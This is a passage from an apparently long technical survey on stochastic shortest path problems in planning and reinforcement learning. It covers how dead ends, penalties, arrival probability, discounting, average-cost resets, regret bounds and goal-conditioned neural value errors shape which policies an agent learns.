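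Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for any discount factor γ below 1, there is a task in which the agent prefers the plan that is less likely to reach the goal.

Even within one task, raising γ may not help if some dead ends have higher costs than others. Teichteil-Königsbuch tested this on a grid where two routes led through doors that could each close forever with probability 0.25. After a door closed, every further move cost 2 on one route and 4 on the other, and the route with the higher cost was the safer one. For γ close to 1, a failure costs roughly 2/(1−γ) on the first route and 4/(1−γ) on the second. Raising γ increases both costs, but the second stays about twice the first, so the agent may take the riskier route if it fails less than twice as often as the safer one. In the experiment, value iteration with γ above 0.99 didn't find the policy with the highest chance of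 reaching the goal.

In a second version of the grid, both routes had the same chance of success. The discounted planners achieved that chance, but their successful runs cost much more than necessary because they had chosen the route where failures had a lower cost. On two standard benchmarks, where all dead ends had the same cost, the discounted planners found the best policy, but only with γ above 0.95 on one and above 0.3 on the other. Teichteil-Königsbuch notes that this minimum can't be known in advance.

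### Paying to give up

A designer can instead state the price of failure openly, as a penalty D. The obvious method is to charge D on entering a dead end, but Kolobov and colleagues found a flaw in it. Suppose a state has one action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

The goal can still be reached from this state, yet the state has a higher cost than a dead end. Raising D doesn't help, because the difference is always ε.

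Their solution is to let the agent give up in any state by paying D. The Bellman equation becomes

J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ c(s,a) + E J(s′) ] }

Giving up is now an action that has cost D and ends the task, like the tow from the ditch in the earlier example. The agent can therefore always end the task from any state, so this is again an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, and value iteration solves it.

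With a cost of 1 per step, plan A costs 20 and plan B costs 2 + 0.1D. The agent gives up at once if D is below about 2.2, takes plan B if D is between 2.2 and 180, and takes plan A if D is higher.

A penalty works well when the loss from failure is known. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone with an expensive concert ticket who has to fly to another city on the day of the concert. A business jet will almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a layover may not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the rational choice.

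Without a known price, the designer has to guess D, and a small change in it can have a large effect. In another of their examples, a safe action costs 3, and a risky one costs 1 but fails half the time. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent may choose either the safe action, which always reaches the goal, or the risky one, which reaches it with probability 0.5.

### Arrival first, cost second

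When failure could cost lives, as on an expedition to climb Mount Everest, Kolobov and colleagues treat its price as infinite. The planner then maximises the chance of arrival and uses cost only to choose between equally safe policies. Let P(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from s. It is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

P(s) = max over a of E P(s′)

The planner keeps only the actions that attain this maximum, and among them it solves

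J(s) = min over a of [ c(s,a) + E( P(s′) J(s′) ) / P(s) ]

J is now the average cost of successful runs only. Multiplying by P(s′)/P(s) turns the probability of moving from s to s′ into its probability given that the run succeeds. Dead ends have P = 0, so they do not affect the average. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, moves 1 and 2 both give the highest chance of reaching the goal, 0.95. Successful runs cost 1.05 on average after move 1 and 2.05 after move 2, so the agent chooses move 1.

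Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same order of priorities in the same year for a wider class of tasks, including those with zero-cost or negative-cost loops. The order matters because an agent that considered only the cost of successful runs would choose move 3, which fails 95% of the time but has a total cost of −1 + 1 = 0 when it succeeds.

The equation for P has the same weakness as a map with free cycles. If the agent can stay where it is, staying and leaving both keep its best chance of arrival at 0.95, but an agent that always stays never arrives. A positive cost for every move again solves the problem, this time through the second calculation.

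Ignoring the cost of failed runs can be wasteful, for example if a drone uses most of its battery before failing. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) solves a version that also counts the cost of a failed run until the goal becomes unreachable. The agent then gives up at no further cost. Under this rule, move 1 costs 1.1 instead of 1.05. In the paper's experiments, its methods were up to ten times as fast as earlier ones. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes both ways of counting cost.

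Kolobov and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty D leads to the same policies as putting arrival first. For plans A and B, D has to exceed the extra cost divided by the gain in probability, which is 18/0.1 = 180. If plan B failed only one time in a million, D would have to exceed 18 million. Freire and Delgado show that no single penalty is large enough for every task.

In practice, a guessed value of D may be enough. Kolobov and colleagues tried D = 500 on 21 planning problems, most of them with unavoidable dead ends. The resulting policy was always also optimal with arrival first, and it was at least ten times faster to compute. In *Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs with Dead Ends*, a workshop version of the work, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld also tried D = 500 million, which changed the solving time by at most a factor of 1.5. Their search used estimates that recognised most dead ends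 and gave them the value D immediately. Without these estimates, solving took orders of magnitude longer, since backups may raise the value of a dead end by only 1 at a time.

The main objection to putting arrival first is that the agent will accept any cost for a tiny increase in its probability of arriving. If one plan costs a million and always arrives, and another costs 1 and arrives 99.9999% of the time, the agent chooses the first. Freire and Delgado describe a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. She can reduce the danger by walking further upstream before swimming, but under this rule she always walks to a bridge 10,000 metres away.

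The rule also fits the Everest example less well than it seems to. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching the summit treats turning back alive and dying as equally bad, because both miss the summit. To take survival into account, a planner has to give the two outcomes different costs or make a safe return part of the goal.

### A limit on the risk

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, also considers the arrival-first rule too conservative, and minimises cost while keeping the probability of failure within a chosen limit, ε. With a limit of 5%, plan B alone is too risky, but an agent that tosses a coin to choose between plans A and B fails exactly 5% of the time. Its average cost is 11 steps, counting 2 steps for each failed run, compared with 20 for plan A. Otsubo's optimal policies are random mixtures of this kind.

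In a simulation, a robot with imprecise steering had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles or the surrounding wall. The table compares the cost of successful runs among 100,000 runs of the safest policy and 100,000 runs under a 5% limit.

| Policy | Average cost on arrival | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | 19.34 | 9 |
| Failure limit of 5% | 16.10 | 3,014 |

The second policy had a 17% lower cost when it succeeded, but it crashed more than 300 times as often. That trade-off may be good for a toy robot and terrible for a car, and the limit ε doesn't account for this difference. When Otsubo also counted the cost of failed runs and raised the cost per step after hitting the wall from 1 to 100, the robot stopped hitting the wall.

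Otsubo also uses a discount factor, but only to estimate the risk. The method replaces the probability of failure with 1 − E[γ^T], where γ^T is 0 for a run that never arrives. This estimate is conservative because it is never lower than the true probability. With γ = 0.999, it gives plan A a 2% risk, even though plan A never fails. This overestimate probably explains much of the gap between the 5% limit and the 3% of runs that failed.

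### A bonus for arriving

Freire and Delgado combine cost and arrival in a single score, which the agent maximises:

E[u(C)] + K × probability of arrival

C is the total cost of a run, u is a bounded utility that decreases as the cost rises, and K is a fixed bonus for reaching the goal. If K is larger than the difference between u's upper and lower bounds, any successful run scores higher than any failed one. The agent can still prefer a slightly riskier policy if its cost is much lower.

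The bonus also limits how much safety the agent will give up. If u lies between 0 and 1, the agent can prefer a riskier policy only if its chance of arrival is more than K/(K + 1) times that of the safer one. With K = 1, a policy that arrives less than half the time can never beat one that always arrives. In an example from Freire and Delgado, one policy arrives 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 and another arrives 89% of the time at a cost of 1. Any K above 89 guarantees that the agent chooses the first, and a smaller K may allow it to choose the second. These guarantees hold on every map, unlike any guarantee from a fixed penalty or discount factor. *GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Silva and Delgado, 2023) presents the score as a way to make arbitrary trade-offs between cost and the chance of arrival.

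A convenient utility is u(C) = e^(−λC), with λ > 0. If every step costs 1, this equals γ^T with γ = e^(−λ), so the score is a discounted reward for arriving plus an undiscounted bonus K. With λ = 0.1, plan A scores 0.135 + K and plan B scores 0.737 + 0.9K, so the agent chooses plan A if K is above about 6.

The drawback is that the agent has to remember how much it has already spent. Suppose K = 1 and the agent has spent C before it chooses between the two plans. Its past spending multiplies the utility part of both scores by e^(−0.1C) but leaves the bonus unchanged. If C is 10, plan B is still better. Once C exceeds about 18, the agent switches to plan A, because the utility difference between the plans has become too small to outweigh the difference in bonus. Without the bonus, past spending would never change the choice, as with any exponential utility.

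*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) proves that this memory can be finite when the utility is exponential. Above a certain past cost, the agent maximises its chance of arrival and no longer needs to track the cost. The paper tests the method on a simulated river with K = 1 and λ = 0.1, and compares it with a rule that prioritises the chance of arrival and uses the exponential utility to break ties.

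| Distance to the bridge | Rule | Chance of arrival | Average cost on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 squares | Arrival first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
| About 50 squares | Utility and bonus | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| About 100 squares | Arrival first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| About 100 squares | Utility and bonus | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer river, accepting a 0.2 percentage point lower probability of success cut the average cost by a third. The agent had to track its accumulated cost up to 44 on the shorter river and 123 on the longer one, and an exact policy may need a separate action for each state at every cost level. Freire and colleagues found that five well-chosen levels were enough to come close to the best score.

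The utility also has to suit the task. In Freire and Delgado's earlier river experiments, when the current was strongest, the score with λ = 0.1 gave a lower chance of arrival than a penalty or a discount did at the same average cost. Their explanation is that although the exponential utility makes the agent risk-averse, its curve has the same shape as γ^T, which makes an agent gamble on a low cost. Reducing λ flattens the curve, which improved the trade-off between arrival and cost in their tests.

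## Why do learners discount tasks that have no discount, and what could replace it?

A discount can represent interest or a fixed probability that the task ends at each step. Neither applies to a robot that fetches parcels, but its designers will usually discount its costs anyway. The discount is then part of the learning method, not the task. It makes the learner's estimates less noisy, keeps them finite, and can limit the harm done by a wrong model.

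### Less noise and finite values

Suppose a trip takes 1,000 steps, and each step's cost includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total cost then has a standard deviation of about 32. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces this to about 7, because the noise in later steps counts for less. If an action at the start saves 5 immediately, a learner that uses discounted costs needs about one-twentieth as many trips to measure the saving equally well. But if the saving comes 500 steps later, discounting shrinks it from 5 to 0.03, and the learner will probably miss it. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same trade-off in methods that improve a policy by small steps in an estimated direction, where a longer effective horizon gives the estimates more variance and less bias.

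A discount also limits how large any value can get. If no step costs more than 1, no policy's discounted cost exceeds 1/(1−γ), even if the policy never reaches the goal. A learner can also end its practice runs early, since with γ = 0.99 all the steps after the first 688 together add less than 0.1 to the discounted cost.

The ceiling matters most when data are scarce. Take the earlier action that costs 1, reaches the goal one time in ten, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Its true expected total cost is 10. A learner that has tried it 20 times might have seen any of these results:

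| Successes in 20 tries | Estimated total cost | Estimated cost, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.78 |

The result in the first row has a 12% probability, so it isn't rare. Discounting makes the estimates much less sensitive to luck, but also to real differences between actions. An action that succeeds 20% of the time has a quarter of the cost of one that succeeds 5% of the time, but with γ = 0.8 its discounted cost is only a third lower.

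### Planning with a model that may be wrong

A planner can overfit a model estimated from a few observations, much as a curve with too many parameters fits the noise in its data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested whether a shorter horizon helps. They scored every policy with the task's discount factor, fixed at 0.99, and varied the planner's discount factor from 0 to 0.99.

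Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to any of five states. For each problem they made 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random moves. The planner estimated a model of the rewards and probabilities from each data set and computed the best policy for that model, which was then scored in the true problem. The data sets with 5 runs included each action in each state 2.5 times on average, and those with 50 runs, 25 times.

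In the plotted problem, the loss fell as the planning discount factor rose from 0, reached a minimum, and rose again before 0.99. Averaged over all the problems, the best planning factor lay between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. So a planner with little data did better with a discount factor well below the one used to evaluate it.

Those numbers shouldn't be applied to a maze. In these random problems, each move can send the agent to any of half the states, so looking far ahead gains little. If a maze's goal is 50 moves away, a planner with γ = 0.5 values a reward of 1 there at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

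A second experiment is closer to a goal-reaching task because its episodes end and the score is the reward collected per episode. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a planner that estimates values from simulated runs, on the RockSample benchmark. The simulator was accurate, but UCT could sample only some of the possible outcomes. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, yet the best planning depth was below 20. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000.

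One explanation starts with the number of policies that can be optimal when the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities can take any values. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal if there are no ties. With γ close to 1, in a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies are each optimal for some set of probabilities. A planner with a high γ therefore has many more policies to choose from, and more chances to pick one that only looks good in its data.

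The number of candidates never falls as γ rises, because slowing the map can offset the higher γ. For example, if every move on a map is given an 89% chance of leaving the agent where it is, all policies rank the same with γ = 0.9 as they did on the original map with γ = 0.5. A policy that was optimal on the original map is therefore also optimal on the slower one.

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

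loss ≤ (H − h) + 2h² √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

H is the task's effective horizon and h is the planner's. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the bias from planning with too short a horizon. The second is the error from the estimated model, which grows with the square of h and shrinks with more data. If we treat the logarithm as a constant, the best h grows in proportion to √n, so four times as much data doubles the best horizon.

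The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. With ten samples per action in a problem like those above and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 100 for every planning factor, even though no policy can lose more than 100.

A designer can choose the planning factor by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model built from the third. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every amount of data they tried. They warn that a model built from a small validation set contains too little randomness, which can make short-sighted policies score better than they should.

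### Invented observations

Later work shows that this kind of protection can go to the wrong actions. Suppose a planner doesn't trust its estimated probabilities, and mixes them with one fixed distribution over next states that is the same for every state and action. If the fixed distribution has weight ε, the discounted future cost of an action becomes

γ(1 − ε) E J(s′) + γε J̄

where J̄ is the average of J under the fixed distribution. The second part is the same for every action in every state. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every step doesn't change which policy is best, so the planner behaves as if it had simply lowered its discount factor to γ(1 − ε). *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for a uniform distribution. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount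 Regularization*, use the equivalence to show what a lower discount factor does to a planner's data.

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to ε = 1/11, or one invented observation for every ten real ones. If a robot has crossed the main corridor 1,000 times and a side door ten times, the lower discount factor adds 100 invented observations for the corridor and only one for the door. This is backwards, because the estimate for the door is the one that needs correcting. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect as a prior that is stronger for actions with more data, and proposes other ways to regularise.

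The problem disappears if every action has been observed equally often, as Jiang and colleagues' theory assumes. A learner rarely collects such even data, because it spends most of its time where it expects to do well. Adding the same number of invented observations to every action would correct the estimates for rarely tried actions the most.

Lowering the discount factor has a similar effect when a learner updates values without a model. Replacing γ with a smaller γ′ lowers the target for each update by (γ − γ′)J(s′), which pulls high values down more than low ones. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* proves for several such methods that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the learner minimises.

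### What the objections cover

Georgiev and colleagues object to discounting because it changes what the robot is trying to do. They propose instead adding up the true cost, in time, energy or money, without a discount until the robot reaches the goal. They accept that a carefully chosen discount factor could keep a robot from avoiding its goal, but they consider this a heuristic without a guarantee. As explained earlier, whether a robot avoids its goal because of discounting depends on the costs, and this never happens when all steps cost the same and the outcome of each move is certain.

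This objection is about the score, so it is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' result, which is about the planner. A designer can judge a robot by the energy it uses before it arrives and still let it plan with γ = 0.95 as long as its model is poor. The designer shouldn't report the discounted cost as the result.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) raises a different objection, which concerns tasks that never end, such as managing a warehouse's stock, when the learner can't store a separate action for every state. Suppose a stock controller can't distinguish weekdays from weekends, so it must either order a lot every day or order a little every day. Ordering a lot may have the higher discounted value starting from a weekday, while ordering a little may have the higher value starting from a weekend. An unrestricted policy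 could order the right amount on both kinds of day. But neither of the two policies available to this controller is better from every state, so the usual definition of an optimal policy doesn't pick one.

To choose between them, we have to decide how much each state counts. Naik and colleagues reject giving all the weight to the starting state, because a system that runs for years may never return to it. They prefer to weight each state by the share of time that the policy spends there. But the discount factor then drops out. If we draw a state according to these shares, the states after one step, two steps and so on follow the same shares, so the expected reward at every step is the policy's average reward, r̄. The discounted sum is

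r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

and every γ ranks the policies in the same order, by r̄.

Common algorithms such as Q-learning don't maximise this weighted sum, because they pick the action that looks best in each state separately. For them, γ still changes the problem, as it did for the robot choosing between the printer and mail loops.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper overstates their argument. Discounted reward from a chosen starting state is a well-defined objective, and their complaint is that it's the wrong one for a task without end. They explicitly exempt episodic tasks, where the sum of rewards is a natural objective. A trip from a fixed start to a goal is such a task, so their argument neither rules out nor supports discounting there. However, they add that some tasks with extremely long episodes are episodic only in name.

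### Average cost with a reset

Naik and colleagues recommend replacing discounting with average reward per step. A goal-reaching task needs some adjustment first, because costs stop at the goal, so every policy that reaches it has an average cost of zero over infinite time. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the average can't distinguish such policies.

Georgiev and colleagues therefore consider a robot that returns to the start each time it reaches the goal and repeats the trip forever. Each arrival also earns a bonus M, which is a negative cost. If a route has a total cost of L and takes T steps, including the return, its average cost is

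(L + M)/T

Suppose route one costs 10 and takes 10 steps, while route two costs 12 and takes 4. The robot can also circle forever without reaching the goal, at a cost of 0.1 per step.

| M | Route one | Route two | Circling | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | Circling |
| −5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.1 | Circling |
| −10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Route one |
| −12 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | Route one |
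| −14 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | Route two |

With too small a bonus, the robot avoids the goal, as it may under discounting. With too large a bonus, it takes the more expensive route because it can collect the bonus more often. Route one is at least as good as route two if

(10 + M)/10 ≤ (12 + M)/4

Multiplying both sides by 40 gives 40 + 4M ≤ 120 + 10M, so M must be at least −13.3. Route one is at least as good as circling if (10 + M)/10 ≤ 0.1, so M must be at most −9. The cheapest route therefore remains optimal only for M between about −13.3 and −9. (Georgiev and colleagues state the same inequality, but the formula they print for the limits produces a pure number instead of a cost. It would put the lower limit here at −0.4.)

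Slow routes can narrow the range of M by lowering its upper limit. A third route that costs 10.5 and takes 20 steps would beat route one if M were above −9.5, because its cost is spread over more steps.

If circling has a positive cost, setting M to minus the cost of the cheapest route always works. With M = −10, route one has an average of zero, and no other route can go below zero because none has a total cost below 10. The same argument holds for random moves if we use expected costs and expected numbers of steps. However, the designer has to know the cost of the cheapest route to set this bonus. A learner could instead search for the right value, since the bonus is too small if the lowest average is above zero and too large if it's below zero.

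No search is necessary if every step costs 1. The average is then 1 + M/T, so any bonus makes the shortest route the best. Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent version with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. They prove that UCRL2, an existing algorithm for average reward, then learns to reach the goal as fast as possible. They also show how the method fails when costs differ and arrivals earn no bonus. If staying put has a low cost and going to the goal costs more than twice as much, the agent gets the lowest average by staying put forever.

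Average reward also has a practical drawback. Dewanto and Gallagher note that its algorithms depend on how the states are connected. If a policy can settle into any of several separate groups of states, it may have a different average in each. A learner that doesn't know these connections in advance has to guess whether this can happen, while discounted methods don't require that information.

### An unknown time to arrival

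The most direct replacement for discounted cost is total cost. Planning researchers had studied how to minimize it since the 1960s, but Tarbouriech and colleagues gave the first algorithm with a guarantee for learning to do so by trial and error in the general case, where some policies never reach the goal.

The main difficulty is that the learner doesn't know how long a trip should take. *Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Pirotta, 2022) compares the three standard settings. A deadline fixes the number of steps in advance, and a discount fixes the effective horizon in advance. With total cost, the number of steps is random, depends on the policy, and is infinite for many policies.

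After 500 steps, a robot may be following a policy that is slow but good, or one that will never reach the goal, and it can't yet tell which. If it gives up too early, it abandons a good policy. If it never gives up, a single trip can have an infinite cost. A deadline or a discount limits the damage one bad policy can do.

Imposing a deadline doesn't fully solve this. Tarbouriech and colleagues warn that with any fixed deadline, the learner may settle on a policy that is best for the deadline but not for the trip, and its extra cost then grows in proportion to the number of trips. They similarly reject discounting because it weakens the incentive to reach the goal at all.

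UC-SSP sets a time limit that changes as it learns. At the start of each trip, it computes a policy for the most favourable model that fits the data reasonably well. This optimism leads it to try actions it knows little about. It follows the policy for enough steps that it would probably reach the goal if the favourable model were right. If it hasn't reached the goal by then, it ignores the costs and tries to finish the trip as fast as possible. This may take several attempts, each with its own limit.

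### How fast the extra cost shrinks

The usual measure of such a learner is its regret, the total cost of all its trips minus the best policy's expected total cost over the same number of trips. Let K be the number of trips, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and B the largest expected cost-to-go of any state under the best policy. Rosenberg and colleagues proved in 2020 that, when each step costs at most 1 and B is at least 1, on some maps every algorithm has regret of at least about B√(SAK).

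*Stochastic Shortest Path* (Tarbouriech, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced EB-SSP, the first algorithm to match this rate without any information about the size of B or the length of a good trip. The paper compares EB-SSP with UC-SSP and with algorithms by Rosenberg and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows.

| Algorithm | Regret | What the learner must be told |
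|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP, 2020 | grows as K^(2/3) | nothing |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020 | B^(3/2) S√(AK) | nothing |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020 | BS√(AK) | B |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2021 | B√(SAK) | B and the length of a good trip |
| EB-SSP, 2021 | B√(SAK) | nothing |

If regret grows as K^(2/3), making a thousand times as many trips cuts the average extra cost per trip by a factor of 10. If it grows as √K, the factor is about 32. (UC-SSP also achieves √K when every step has a positive cost.)

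These guarantees become useful only after a very large number of trips. With 100 states, 4 actions and B = 10, the main term of EB-SSP's bound is 20,000 after 10,000 trips, or 2 per trip. But the bound also includes B³S³A, which is 4 billion regardless of the number of trips. The main term exceeds it only after about 4 × 10¹⁴ trips. The algorithm may do much better than its bound. All these results also assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action.

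EB-SSP contains a discount of its own. After trying an action n times, it adds one invented observation in which the action led straight to the goal. The estimated probabilities of all other outcomes are therefore multiplied by n/(n + 1). Since the goal has a cost-to-go of zero, the estimated future cost of the action is

n/(n + 1) × average J of the next states observed

This is the usual backup with a discount factor of n/(n + 1). The factor is 0.5 after one try and 0.9 after nine, and it approaches 1 as data accumulate. Under these probabilities every policy eventually reaches the goal, so value iteration converges. Convergence is also a reason for using an ordinary discount. But here the discount is strongest for the actions the learner has tried least, the reverse of what Rathnam and colleagues found for a constant factor. Because the discount fades, the learner ends up minimising the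 total cost.

The algorithm also lowers the estimated cost of rarely tried actions, to make the learner more likely to try them. It recomputes its policy whenever the number of times any action has been tried doubles, even in the middle of a trip, because the current policy might never finish the trip. If some actions may have zero cost, the algorithm raises very small costs to a small positive minimum, which serves the same purpose as the extra cost that planners add to every step.

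### When some actions are free

A learner with low regret may still be unable to name a good policy and stop learning. In a task with a deadline, low regret guarantees that a policy picked at random from those the learner used is good on average. Pirotta explains why this fails for total cost. The learner may have followed a policy for a while, then switched for lack of progress. The actual cost of the trip was finite, but the expected cost of following that policy forever could be infinite.

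Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, therefore asked how many samples a learner needs before it can commit to a policy whose expected cost is within ε of the best. They first gave the learner a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. Leaving out logarithms, the hardest problems require about

(B/c_min) × B²SA/ε²

samples, where c_min is the lowest cost of any action. B/c_min is the longest that the best policy could take on average, since each step costs at least c_min and the total is at most B.

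The learner has to rule out slow alternatives, so it needs this many even if the best policy is much faster. Suppose each attempt at one action costs 1 and succeeds 10% of the time, while each attempt at another costs 0.01 and succeeds 0.1% of the time. Both have an expected total cost of 10. To estimate either cost to within about 10%, the learner needs around 100 successes, which takes 1,000 attempts at the first action and 100,000 at the second.

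As c_min approaches zero, the number of samples grows without limit, and with free actions some problems can't be learned at all. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent can stay where it is for free or go to the goal for ½. The learner tries staying n times, and nothing ever happens. Three worlds fit what it has seen:

- staying never leads anywhere;
- staying has a 1 in n chance of leading to the goal for free, so the agent should stay;
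- staying has a 1 in n chance of leading to a state where the only way on costs 1, so the agent should go to the goal at once.

In the second and third worlds, the probability of seeing nothing in n tries is still about 37%. Whether the learner commits to staying or to leaving, in one of these worlds its choice is ½ worse than the best one. More samples don't help, because the argument works for any n.

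A small penalty for staying removes the problem. If each step of waiting has a penalty of 0.01, waiting for a free ride to the goal is worthwhile only if the ride comes more than once in 50 steps on average. A few hundred tries would usually show whether it does.

Discounting also removes the problem, but only by giving little weight to costs that come late. In the third world with n = 10,000 and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of staying is less than 0.01, even though the agent waits about 10,000 steps on average and then has to take the move that costs 1. Chen and colleagues note that discounted tasks and tasks with deadlines can always be learned from a finite number of samples, and conclude that learning total cost is strictly harder.

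If the learner knows an upper limit on the best policy's average time to the goal, that limit can replace B/c_min in the formula when it's smaller, and zero-cost actions are no longer an obstacle. Chen and colleagues' algorithm then learns with a deadline at least 18 times as long as this limit and adds a penalty if the agent misses it. After a miss, the agent restarts the same schedule from its current state. The penalty must be at least as large as the expected cost of a whole round from any state, counting the penalty itself. It then covers the cost of restarting, so the policy's true total cost is no higher than its estimated cost with the deadline.

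A real robot has to travel to a state to learn about it, because it has no simulator that lets it jump there. Chen and colleagues prove that learning this way can require a number of samples that grows exponentially. Some states may be so hard to reach that the learner has no data about them, yet so hard to leave without the right sequence of actions that even rare visits greatly worsen average performance. With 4 actions and 20 such states, the learner needs on the order of 4²⁰/ε samples, where 4²⁰ is about a trillion.

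They avoid this by adding an action that leads to the goal from any state at a fixed cost, like the tow from the ditch. The learner can use it whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state, which limits the cost of not knowing the way. If every action also has a positive cost, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially. It still grows with the cost of the added action, because a higher cost makes rare accidents matter more, and the learner needs more trips to find out how rare they are.

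## What happens when a neural network must learn values for distant goals?

A humanoid robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't fill in a table with a value for every state, which the guarantees for learning total cost assume it can do. It uses a neural network instead, a function with many adjustable parameters that extends values from the states in its training data to similar ones. These values are never exact, and small errors in them can do a lot of harm when the goal is far away.

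### One function for many goals

A robot usually has more than one possible goal. A goal-conditioned value, V(s,g), takes the goal g as a second input, so one network can serve all of them. The idea goes back to Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). Many recent methods give a reward of 1 on arrival and make an arrival after d steps worth γ^d. (The goal rewards in earlier sections were worth γ^(d−1), which ranks routes in the same way.) If every move has a certain outcome, then

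V(s,g) = γ^d, and so d = log V / log γ

where d is the length of the shortest route. With γ = 0.99, for example, a value of 0.605 means that the goal is 50 steps away. The network has in effect learned the distance between every pair of states, but the distances become hard to read off as they grow.

| Steps to the goal | Value, γ = 0.99 | Change from one further step | Value, γ = 0.999 | Change from one further step |
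|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.004 | 0.905 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.0000004 | 0.368 | 0.0004 |

With γ = 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of 0.000043, and one more step lowers this by 1%. A network whose values are off by 0.001 can't distinguish between any two goals more than about 690 steps away.

A higher γ makes differences in value larger far from the goal but smaller near it. At d steps from the goal, one more step changes the value by γ^d(1−γ). This change is largest when γ = d/(d+1), so the effective horizon should be about as long as the trip. At 1,000 steps, even the best γ gives a change of only 0.0004. An undiscounted step count would change by 1 per step but range up to 1,000, so the network would need a precision of one part in 1,000, compared with about one part in 2,700 for the best γ. Discounting therefore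 requires only about 2.7 times more precision if γ suits the distance, but no single γ suits all the goals that one network has to learn.

The choice of training loss matters too. Squared error gives the same penalty for predicting 0.02 when the correct value is 0.01 as for predicting 0.51 when it is 0.50. With γ = 0.99, the first mistake corresponds to an error of 69 steps and the second to only 2. Binary cross-entropy, a loss designed for probabilities, penalises the first mistake about 16 times as heavily as the second. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found that binary cross-entropy generally worked better, which they attribute to its sensitivity to small differences between low values.

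### Errors that build up

A one-step backup for a goal-conditioned value is

Q(s,a,g) ← γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′,g)

The right-hand side is itself an estimate by the network. Like a Bellman–Ford sweep, each backup carries information one step further from the goal, so it takes T successive backups to reach a state T steps away. Each backup is exact on a map, but in a network it passes on the errors of the backups before it.

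If every backup leaves the value 0.5% too high and γ = 0.99, each further step multiplies the value by about 0.995 instead of 0.99, so a goal 1,000 steps away appears to be only 504 steps away. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but taking the maximum over actions tends to select values that are too high.

Park and colleagues tested this on a simulated combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a line. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 1, so discounting can't explain any failure. They compared one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version, which adds up 64 observed rewards before it uses an estimate. For a lock with 4,096 states, this shortens the chain of backups from 4,096 to 64.

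As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster. Its values were also much less accurate, although both learners fitted their training targets about equally well. The errors grew with distance from the goal, as expected if each backup adds error. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. However, the test favours long backups, because every 64-step segment in the data consisted entirely of right actions or entirely of wrong ones.

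### A thousand times more data

Park and colleagues then asked whether more data could solve the problem. Their learners worked offline, from a fixed set of recorded moves, and couldn't try anything themselves. The tasks came from OGBench, a public collection of simulated robot tasks:

- moving eight cubes to given positions;
- solving a "Lights Out" puzzle by pressing buttons with a robot arm, with 20 buttons in one version and 24 in another;
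- steering a humanoid through a giant maze.

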